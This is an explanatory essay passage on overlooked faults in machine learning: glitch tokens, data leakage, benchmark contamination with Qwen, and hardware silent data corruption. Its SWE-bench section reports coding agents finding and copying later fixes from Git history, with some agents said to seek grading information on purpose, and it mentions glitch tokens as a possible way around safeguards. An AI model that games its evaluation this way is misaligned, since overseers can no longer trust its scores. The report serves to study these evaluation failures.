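They first ranked the tokens by how little training they seemed to have had. For models with separate input and output vectors, they used the length of the input vector, since weight decay shrinks the unused ones. For the rest, they took some tokens that were almost certainly unused and averaged their output vectors to get a reference vector u. The indicator for each token was its cosine distance from u:

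Cᵢ = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (|eᵢ| |u|)

This is zero if the two vectors point in the same direction, as untrained vectors should. OLMo, an open model, made it possible to check the indicators, because its developers could supply counts of how often each token occurred in training. The indicators tracked these counts closely, for common tokens as well as rare ones.

Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with three prompts that would make almost any normal token the obvious next one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% on all three prompts. In OLMo, testing the whole vocabulary found only 16 more under-trained tokens than testing the top 2%.

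Every model had some under-trained tokens, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary, though several fell outside this range:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

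The figure for Qwen is probably too low. Of the tokens that Land and Bartolo tested in that model, 83% failed, so more failing tokens very likely lay just beyond the 2% cutoff.

The first four rows are good evidence that a main cause is training the tokeniser and the model on different text. GPT-NeoX's tokeniser and model were trained on the same dataset. OLMo uses that tokeniser but was trained on other data, and it has about 18 times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokeniser, has three times as many as GPT-2 XL. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

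Some remedies take little effort. Developers can turn every token into text, run the tokeniser on that text and check whether it returns the same token. Land and Bartolo found that more than 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models failed this check, so no input text could produce them.

### Newer models

The fault also appears in newer models. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) lists the odd tokens that its author found in about a day of testing the two models. The basic method was still to ask the model to repeat a token. In a note on this work, Willison (2025) highlighted the token " Nameeee", which the models treated sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

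OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, but its *gpt-oss* documentation describes their training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Outsiders therefore looked for clues in the models' token vectors. *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), by Lennart Finke (writing as fi-le), reports about 936 tokens with very short vectors, or 0.47% of the vocabulary.

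Most of the 936 could be unused reserved tokens rather than glitch tokens. OpenAI had added roughly a thousand tokens to a tokeniser of about 200,000, for formatting chats and similar purposes.

Finke also argued that GPT-5 had learned from phrases on adult websites. Land and Bartolo had already found phrases from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app, in GPT-4o's tokeniser. A phrase in the vocabulary shows only that the text used to build the tokeniser contained it. Showing that the model was also trained on the phrase requires evidence from the model, such as a well-trained vector or a correct explanation of the phrase.

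A reader of the LessWrong version of Finke's article objected that many things affect a vector's length, and that the argument depends on how OpenAI applied weight decay. The objection is fair. The OLMo results show that length can track frequency very well, but OpenAI has not published the token counts needed for the same check on gpt-oss.

### How much it mattered

The best-established use of these tokens is to identify the model behind a product. ChatGPT and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 reliably read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", while text-davinci-002 read it as "disperse". Older instruction-following models behaved differently. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023) index lists a post on this method by the users janus and jdp.

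Land and Bartolo did the same with the "medium" model from the French company Mistral. It could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Meta's Llama 2. This added to the evidence from a leaked early version that Mistral had built the model on Llama 2.

It is less certain how much the tokens can tell us about training data. Such information could be useful because developers rarely disclose enough for outsiders to tell whether a model has already seen the questions on a test.

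Land and Bartolo asked models to put a list of passwords on separate lines without changing any of them. OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o miscopied many of the under-trained strings in the list, and sometimes could not then tell the wrong version from the original. A program that relied on such a model to copy data could silently corrupt it, although the strings in this test were chosen to cause errors.

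Other feared effects remain unconfirmed. Land and Bartolo warn that attackers might use such tokens to get around a model's safeguards. They cite earlier research on manipulating models, in which some of the same tokens appeared. A 2023 post, *Anomalous tokens might disproportionately affect complex language tasks*, proposed that the tokens do more damage in difficult tasks than in simple ones. Its author withdrew the claim after finding that the code had tested ordinary tokens by mistake.

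According to Efficient Ops' *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Randomly Inserts the Chinese Character "极"*, the model put this character into its output unprompted, which broke code and data files. This was probably a different fault from those caused by rarely seen tokens, because 极 is a common character and the suggested causes were contaminated data or a shortcut the model had learned.

Nobody appears to have traced a serious harm to an under-trained token. This is not very surprising, because strings that are rare in training text are usually rare in what users type. The risk is greater when a model processes logs or code unlike its training text, or when an attacker chooses the input.

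SolidGoldMagikarp easily passes the first two of the four tests for an ignored glitch, because the fault looked small and someone saw it a year before it became famous. It passes the third only in the sense that nobody followed up. On the fourth, the documented consequences are wrong answers and some unintended disclosure, which are too minor to make the glitch consequential in the way a damaged product or an injured person would.

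The strongest argument for taking the behaviour more seriously is that it was hard to predict. A later reviewer of Rumbelow and Watkins' post on LessWrong argued that it seems unsurprising only now that people know the mechanism. The 2021 notes support this, because their author guessed the mechanism correctly and still did not foresee what the models would do.

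## Leakage that made models look better than they were

Leakage occurs when a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, which makes its measured performance too high. It is harder to notice than a miscopied glitch token because its usual symptom is a good score. For example, a model that predicts the next day's rain using the next day's umbrella sales would do very well on past data but be useless for a real forecast, because nobody would have those sales figures yet.

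Overfitting also makes a model look good. An overfitted model has learned accidental details of its training examples, so it does well on those and worse on new ones. Researchers hold back part of their data as a test set to catch this, but leakage makes that test unreliable.

### How random labels become predictable

Suppose a researcher has 20 patients and 1,000 measurements of each. Separate coin tosses decide whether each measurement is "high" or "low" and whether each patient counts as sick or healthy. No method can average better than 50% accuracy on new patients.

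The researcher first looks through all 20 patients for the measurement that best matches the labels, counting "high" as a guess of "sick". The chance that any one measurement matches at least 17 labels is

P = (1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 1,351 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0013

where the four numbers in the sum are the ways to match exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 labels. Among 1,000 measurements, about 1.3 will do this well by luck, so the best one usually matches 17 or more.

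The researcher then splits the patients at random into 10 for training and 10 for testing. A measurement that matches 17 of the 20 will match, on average, 8.5 of the 10 test patients. The researcher can truthfully report about 85% accuracy on patients held back from training, even though the labels are random.

If the researcher splits the data first, the search covers only the 10 training patients. Each measurement has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all 10, so about one of the 1,000 will. That measurement is right for about five of the 10 test patients, and the drop from 100% to 50% reveals the overfitting. In the leaky version there is no such drop, because both scores are about 85%.

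### Leakage across the sciences

This mistake is common in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews in which researchers had checked the use of machine learning in their own fields. They sort leakage into eight types, which fall into three groups:

- The researchers fail to keep the test data separate. They may have no test set at all, process both sets together, choose features using both, or leave duplicates that end up in both.
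- The model uses a feature that it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test set differs from the cases that the scientific claim is about. It may contain data from before the training period or further samples from the same patients, or the researchers may have left out the difficult cases, as one study of autism diagnosis did.

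The first group partly overlaps with overfitting. A paper without a test set is a textbook case of overfitting, but Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage because the reported score comes from data the model has already seen.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews in 17 fields, which together reported leakage in 294 papers. An earlier version of their paper, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gave a total of 329. The total probably fell because they counted more strictly. The earlier version included all 62 papers from a review of radiology and all 30 from a review of computer security, while the later one counts 16 and 22.

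That list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024. One review, in law, accounts for 156 of the papers. Another, in clinical epidemiology, found problems in 48 of 71 papers. The listed cause is choosing features on the training and test data together, as in the coin-toss example.

Kapoor and Narayanan call their figures a lower bound, since most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code. The figures don't show what share of all research is affected, because people may be more likely to review a field when they already suspect trouble. A leak also doesn't prove that a paper's conclusion is false. To find that out, someone has to remove the leak and run the analysis again.

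### Civil-war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan examined research that predicts civil wars from data such as national income, poverty and type of government. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. From 2016 onwards, several papers reported much better, near-perfect results from more complex models, such as the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

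A search found 124 papers. Twelve of them focused on predicting civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the twelve contained errors. These four, all published in leading journals, were the only ones of the twelve that claimed complex models beat logistic regression.

Three of the leaks involved imputation, the common practice of filling gaps in a table with estimates. Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) imputed the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) incorrectly reused a table whose gaps had already been filled. In the fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), some of the inputs were stand-ins for civil war itself.

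Imputation can leak the answer. Suppose the growth rate is missing for a country that had a civil war that year. A program may fill the gap by looking at similar rows, and it may use the presence of a war to judge similarity. If it does, it will insert a growth rate typical of countries at war, and a model can learn to recognise the inserted values.

A common measure of such predictions is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random case with a war than to a random case without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

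After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, the complex models' lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The older logistic regression models did about as well even though their designers had wanted to explain past wars, not to make the most accurate predictions. The leaks had affected both kinds of model, but the complex ones picked up the accidental patterns more easily.

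The scores were also hard to trust because nine of the twelve papers did not test whether the differences between models could be due to chance. One of the twelve, which had no leak, reported an AUC of 0.85 from test data with only 11 outbreaks of war. The 95% confidence interval for that AUC runs from 0.66 to 0.95.

At the time, the near-perfect results seemed to come from better methods. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that successes in tasks such as image recognition had led researchers to overestimate what could be predicted. Reviewers could not have found the errors by reading the papers, and journals often don't require code or data during review. The leaks were discovered only because the original researchers had shared their code and data.

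Removing the leaks removed the advantage, so their effect is well documented. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't describe anyone noticing signs of the leaks earlier and dismissing them, so these papers are better examples of undetected faults than of ignored ones.

### A sepsis warning that followed the doctors

In hospitals, the missing information is often a doctor's opinion. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, offers a model that regularly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records.

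Epic told hospitals that the first version of its sepsis model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test on about 38,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

That gap does not by itself prove leakage, because models often do worse in a new hospital and results depend on how researchers define sepsis and when they say it began. A later Michigan study (Kamran et al., 2024) examined the leak more directly by grouping predictions by what clinicians had already done.

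A doctor who suspects sepsis acts before the formal criteria are met. Suppose a patient looks confused and feverish at 10:00. The doctor orders a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) and starts antibiotics, and both orders go into the electronic record. At 10:15 the model reads the record and raises its estimate of the patient's risk. At 13:00 the patient's test results meet the definition of sepsis. An evaluation that measures from 13:00 would count the model's warning as nearly three hours early, even though the doctor had already acted on the same suspicion.

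Even a model that did nothing but repeat the doctor's decision could score well. Suppose doctors order blood cultures for 80% of the patients who turn out to have sepsis and for 10% of the others. If the model gives every patient with an order a high risk and everyone else a low one, its AUC is

0.8 × 0.9 + ½ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.85

The first product is the chance that the sepsis patient has an order and the other patient doesn't. The rest counts ties as half. Before doctors place any orders, this model gives everyone the same risk, so its AUC is 0.5.

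Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.62 for the Epic model when they counted only predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of this version. Scoring methods can contribute to such differences, because many researchers use the highest risk the model gave each patient, which may come after treatment has started.

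Some of the drop may be due to early predictions being harder to make. But the result still matters, because the model is meant to warn clinicians about patients whose condition they have not yet recognised. Whether a feature leaks depends on when people will use the prediction and what for. Treatment orders, for example, would be a legitimate input for estimating how many intensive-care beds a hospital will need tomorrow.

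An AUC of around 0.8 did not look suspicious because it was plausible for a useful medical model. Hospitals mostly relied on the developer for this figure. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, while official guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis.

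Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own data. In a validation study of 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but it raised many alerts, most of them false. Its inputs still include medications given and procedures performed, so a high AUC shows that the model can detect sepsis early only if it is calculated from predictions made before treatment.

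### Random rewards and Qwen's mathematics

Test questions easily leak into language models' training data because developers use huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post the questions and their solutions. In the first half of 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning could make a model much better at mathematics with hardly any supervision. One method trained the model on a single solved problem, and another treated the model's own most common answer as correct. Many of these groups experimented on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

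In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that should not have worked. They used GRPO, a method that compares answers within a group, and tested the model on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition-style problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
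| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards improved the model nearly three quarters as much as correct ones. The same rewards did little for most models outside the Qwen family and made some worse. Shao and colleagues also tried the single-problem and common-answer methods on other models and found that these methods often gave no improvement.

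#### Code without a computer

The first explanation was that training brought out an ability the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code and made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

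Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how often Qwen used code. When they made it begin each answer with a sentence about using Python, its score rose by 15 points without any training, while Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6 points. Rewarding the right format no longer helped Qwen if the reward also required an answer without Python. But training on wrong answers still improved its MATH-500 score under that restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation.

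Under GRPO, an answer with a random reward is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out on average and not favour code. Shao and colleagues attributed the preference for code to clipping, the cap that prevents very large updates.

Clipping typically takes effect when a token's probability moves more than 20% from its old value. With random rewards, it pushes the probability back towards that 20% range on average. A token that started at 0.5 can rise above 0.6 or fall below 0.4, so clipping can push it in either direction. A token that started at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is impossible for a probability, so it can leave the range only by falling below 0.68, and clipping then pushes it up. As a result, tokens that the model already strongly prefers become even more likely.

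When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the model no longer improved reliably, and different runs rose or fell by chance.

#### The contamination explanation

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that the model was remembering the test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models could write the remaining 40% word for word.

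| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen could not complete problems from the two newest tests. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the older problems in training.

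To test whether contamination caused the gains, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, and trained Qwen on 700 at a time. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance on the 300 problems held back. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable improvement, and rewarding the opposite of the correct judgement quickly ruined the model.

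They concluded that spurious rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. There was also a hint of this in the original paper. Random rewards had added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

But the new test differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. It consists of long sums with fractions and cubes rather than competition problems, and the reward measured how close an answer was instead of marking it right or wrong. Shao and colleagues had also found that Qwen could still solve familiar problems after they changed the numbers, which is hard to do from a memorised answer alone.

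#### Replies and later evidence

Part of the gain may have come from an error in the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format greatly lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the apparent learning only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that several papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured their starting models badly.

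Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) published the main reply to the contamination explanation, *Exploration vs Exploitation*, in December. They found similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ, so memorised tests could not explain everything. The Llama result is stronger evidence because QwQ comes from the Qwen team. They also calculated that the clipping effect is too small to teach the model anything directly. They argue that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, which helps only sometimes.

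The disagreement continued through 2026. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) pursued the memory explanation, looking for how such training switches a model from reasoning to stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the problems with strings of random tokens and trained a version of OLMo 2 on them with coin-toss rewards. The outcome depended heavily on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper argues that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. In October 2026 the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) still treated the question as open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping.

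Contamination of MATH-500 is therefore well established, but it is unclear how much of the gains it explains. The explanations can both be true, since a model can become more likely both to use a familiar method and to recall a familiar answer.

Shao and colleagues changed their emphasis between versions of their paper. In June 2025 they suggested that training must be bringing out useful reasoning learned earlier. In February 2026 their revised abstract added that random rewards can produce large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The ICML 2026 version, also called *Spurious Rewards*, recommends that researchers include such rewards as a control. The coin-toss example uses the same check. If a method still appears to succeed when the input is noise, its other successes should be rechecked.

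A 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, had already reported that the training data of some models, including early versions of Qwen, might contain parts of widely used tests. Researchers still used Qwen as their standard model because its weights were open and it was good at mathematics. People had read the warning, but nobody was responsible for acting on it. As a result, researchers drew a series of conclusions about training methods that often didn't hold for other models.

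### Fixes left in the history of SWE-bench

A model can also find the answers during the test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model receives a project as it was before someone fixed a bug, along with the bug report. It writes a fix, and the benchmark runs the project's tests to check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works.

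Programmers store such projects in Git, a system that records every change. The benchmark's developers had written code to hide changes made after the bug report, but it missed some. In September 2025, users reported that some coding agents (models that can run commands and edit files) had searched the project's history and found the later fix. This took only a command that lists past changes, which programmers routinely use to understand bugs.

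This looked like a solved task in the results because a copied fix passes the same tests as an original one. Someone had to read the agent's commands to notice that the fix was copied.

Members of the SWE-bench team called the fault a classic bug and patched it. They said it had affected a tiny fraction of agents in a tiny fraction of their runs, and the overall trends still held. One member thought it had gone unnoticed for so long because only recent models exploited it, perhaps having learned to during reinforcement learning. Some agents do seek out grading information on purpose, but looking at a project's history is also a normal part of programming.

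If the team's estimate was right, its reason for accepting the existing scores was sensible. But counting the agents seen reading a later fix doesn't show what they would have scored without it. Running the same agents with and without the history would measure the effect better.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, under stricter conditions. It deleted the history before each run and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages. It reports a growing gap between the normal scores and the stricter ones. Because Cursor changed both conditions, the gap can't be attributed to the history alone. Cursor also has its own benchmark, built from private code, and prefers tests of that kind.

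Many models have probably seen the later fixes in training, because the projects in SWE-bench are popular and public, and deleting the history doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Researchers have found that models can often name the file that needs changing from the bug report alone. Their accuracy is up to 47 percentage points lower on projects outside the benchmark. In the original SWE-bench, the bug report or the comments below it also contained the solution in about a third of one agent's successful fixes.

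SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its standing as a measure of the best models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, citing faulty tests and evidence that models had seen the solutions in training. A group of 93 software developers had checked the tasks, with three people reviewing each one, but Epoch AI estimates on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that 5–10% still contain errors.

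Even a fix that an agent found honestly may not be good enough to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers of such projects to review fixes by five models, along with the original human fixes. It concluded that the maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes that passed the tests.

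## Processors that give wrong answers without an error message

The faults described so far were in software or data, but sometimes a processor itself gets the arithmetic wrong. A wrong result from hardware without an error message is called silent data corruption. A chip might multiply 7 by 8, get 57 and carry on.

Unlike a crash, which stops the program and usually leaves a message, a processor's wrong answer can go unnoticed. Servers routinely catch memory errors because they store data with an error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a block of memory and detect two. If it detects two, the program halts. But ECC protects only the stored value, so if the processor gets a multiplication wrong, the wrong product is stored as if it were correct.

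Harmless rounding differences are hard to tell apart from corruption. Processors keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Chips that add many numbers in parallel don't always use the same order, so two working chips can give slightly different results. This makes it easy to dismiss a real error as rounding, as many people did with the averaging error in gradient accumulation.

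### Why a faulty chip is right most of the time

A processor has billions of transistors, and each operation uses only some of them. The numbers in a calculation also determine which transistors switch, so a defect may affect only one kind of operation or only certain values. Some defects make a signal arrive too late, so the circuit reads the wrong bit. Heat, voltage and heavy use affect whether this happens, so a chip can pass a test and later fail under load.

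Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 faulty GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most often used to train AI) from the Chinese company ByteDance. They tested six number formats on four GPUs that made mistakes in matrix multiplication. One failed only with 32-bit numbers and another only with 64-bit numbers. In another test, one GPU made 32-bit errors only when the inputs fell within certain ranges.

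Chips that pass their tests can also develop faults later. At ByteDance, tests before the chips went into service found only 25% of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year. According to the manufacturer's analysis, repeated heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Once a GPU starts making errors, it usually makes more of them over time.

### A file with a size of zero

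Two papers from 2021 made the problem widely known. In *Cores that don't count*, Peter Hochschild, Rama Govindaraju and colleagues at Google describe "mercurial" cores. A core is one of the units in a processor that execute instructions, and a mercurial one occasionally computes the wrong result. Most system software is written on the assumption that a core either works or stops, and for decades factory tests were good enough that programmers could believe this. Hochschild and colleagues add that a small change to a program can make a faulty core much more or less reliable, so an engineer who sees errors begin after a software update would naturally blame the update.

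The other paper, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021), came from Facebook, now Meta. According to the paper, earlier research had mostly attributed such errors to radiation, which flips a bit once, at random. Studies with artificial faults had estimated their rate at about one in a million. Facebook found errors that recurred on the same processors. It tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors, very roughly one in a thousand.

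Their main example began with missing files. Facebook stored files compressed, and before decompressing one, a program calculated its size to check that it was greater than zero. For some files that were not empty, the program calculated a size of zero and skipped them. Applications that needed the files then failed, and the system reported a critical loss of data. The same job succeeded on most attempts, which made the fault hard to reproduce.

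Dixit and colleagues don't list the engineers' first suspects, but they describe how the search narrowed:

1. Several teams switched on logging for every step on every machine in the cluster. This led them to one machine, whose own logs showed nothing wrong.
2. They reproduced the fault on that machine alone. It still came and went, because the program was running several calculations at once on different cores.
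3. When they ran one calculation at a time, the fault became consistent for certain values on core 59.
4. On that core, the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ always came out as 0 instead of 156. For 1.1⁵² the core gave the correct answer, 142.
5. They traced the program down to the processor's basic instructions, which filled 430,000 lines, and reduced these to a 60-line test that reproduced the error.

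The core also gave wrong answers other than zero, such as 32,809 for the whole-number part of 1.1¹⁰⁷, when the correct value is 26,854. Such an error would pass the check for an empty file and could cut a decompressed file short. Facebook ran the finished test on other machines and found more faulty ones.

The paper documents that a tiny fault caused the missing files, but it doesn't describe anyone dismissing an earlier report of the fault. Engineers discounted such faults more generally because they thought of hardware errors as rare and random, so they had little reason to look for a core that always got the same sum wrong.

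### How one wrong number reaches every machine

Large language models train on thousands of chips that update the same model together. Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, describe each step with three calculations, here in slightly simplified form:

gᵢ = f(xᵢ, θ)

G = Σ gᵢ

θ′ = u(θ, G)

Machine i uses its share of the data, xᵢ, and the current weights, θ, to compute a gradient, gᵢ. The machines add up their gradients and each receives the total, G. Each then uses G to compute the new weights, θ′.

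If one machine gets gᵢ wrong, every machine receives the wrong total and makes the same wrong update. Their copies of the model still match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The damage depends on which bit is wrong. Flipping the lowest bit of the 32-bit number 0.1 changes its value by less than one part in ten million. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.1 into about 3.4 × 10³⁷, which far outweighs the other machines' contributions. Programs often cap the size of an update, which limits the damage from such large errors.

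An error in the last calculation leaves one machine with different weights from the rest, much as the software bug in BLOOM's training did. The machines can detect this with little computation by comparing checksums, which are short numbers computed from all the weights. The comparison doesn't work when each machine stores only part of the weights, because there are no copies to compare.

Elsen and colleagues once found that a third of their machines had one checksum and the rest had another. The machines passed their sums around a ring, so an error in copying a finished sum reached every machine further along. The checksums could not show which group was right.

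#### Replaying a step

The three worked at the AI company Adept, where the loss in a training run had suddenly become NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero). They restarted from the last good checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The NaN came back, but at a different step.

This was suspicious but proved little, because training normally varies between runs. They made the run deterministic, so that healthy hardware would produce exactly the same numbers every time. The NaN still appeared at different steps, though the numbers matched exactly until then. In one run, the loss instead differed slightly from all the earlier runs, which nobody would have noticed in ordinary training.

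To find the faulty machine, Elsen and colleagues ran the same job separately on every machine until one gave a different result. It took less than 1,000 seconds. After they replaced that machine, training ran for weeks without a NaN. The ECC counters had shown nothing unusual. They could not determine whether the fault had affected their earlier runs.

Deterministic replay works because two healthy chips given identical inputs and a fixed order of operations must produce the same output, bit for bit. ByteDance now has two halves of a cluster process the same data and compares their checksums to find the faulty group. Training continues on the remaining machines while engineers look for the faulty GPU.

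Replay has to reproduce the original work closely. Conventional hardware tests, which repeat standard calculations, missed more than 60% of the faulty GPUs at ByteDance. Some GPUs produced an error in every replay and others in only one in 100 million. Closer monitoring can also hide the fault, because it slows the chip and changes its timing. The error rates of two faulty GPUs fell when Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring.

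### How often it happens

Google's engineers wrote in *Gemini* (2023), the report on the first Gemini models, that they could expect silent data corruption to affect training every week or two. This was the first public figure for large language models. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs and attributes six of the 419 unexpected interruptions (1.4%) to silent data corruption. That is one every nine days, close to Google's estimate, though both figures leave out errors that nobody noticed.

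Google gave a more detailed count in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). In earlier runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat many steps that might be corrupt. The newer system immediately replays any step with suspicious measurements. It replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these replays confirmed a hardware error, which is about one step in 6,700 overall. Google could tolerate about 16 false alarms for every real fault because a replay takes little compute and the system found faulty chips within minutes. Steps that looked normal were not replayed, so the true error rate could be higher.

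Meta's newest figures come from a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) attributes 37 interruptions, or 5.5%, to numerical problems and silent corruption. That share is about four times the one for Llama 3, but the category is broader and includes NaN errors, so corruption itself may not have risen that much. All 37 interruptions came from seven machines, and finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million.

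Replay had identified 40 faulty GPUs at ByteDance by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. They report that their system detects 100% of confirmed cases, but those cases exclude any GPU whose errors nobody has noticed. When they inserted artificial errors, the system caught 91% of them.

### Training on machines known to be faulty

These counts measure how often companies found corruption, but not what it does to a model. Ma, Pei and colleagues measured that in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), using 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for producing silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. The healthy machines always produced identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty one.

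The team examined the errors at three levels. For individual calculations, it overwrote the faulty machine's results with the correct ones after each part of the model, so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On the worst machine, about 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while others made errors extremely rarely. Some wrong values were more than 100 times too large or too small.

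For single training steps, the team gave both machines the same weights before each step and compared their gradients:

noise ratio = |g′ − g| / |g|

Here g is the correct gradient, g′ is the faulty machine's, and the bars stand for the length of a vector. The highest ratio on any machine was 5.1%. In a run with 2,000 machines that contribute equally, an error of that size on one of them would change the total by about 0.003%.

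Finally, the team let the errors accumulate. In pre-training, the faulty machines had nearly the same loss as the healthy ones, but the weights steadily drifted apart. The rate of drift was similar on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that even a small error can push training onto a different path, after which the training process causes most of the divergence.

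A faulty processor can change the course of training without making the model worse. The team also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On most faulty machines, the model did about as well as on a healthy one. Its answers differed from those on the healthy machine no more than they did when a healthy machine processed the training examples in another order.

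The one serious exception was on a reading test called CosmosQA, where the model trained on a healthy machine scored 90.79% and the one trained on faulty machine 6 scored zero. Random guessing would score above zero, so this model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Its loss had jumped near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. Models on other faulty machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered.

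This experiment is the best evidence available because the faults were real, but it differs from a large training run. Each model ran entirely on one faulty machine, which made the effects more visible. The models were also fairly small and the pre-training runs short, so the runs may have ended before serious trouble appeared.

#### Artificial faults

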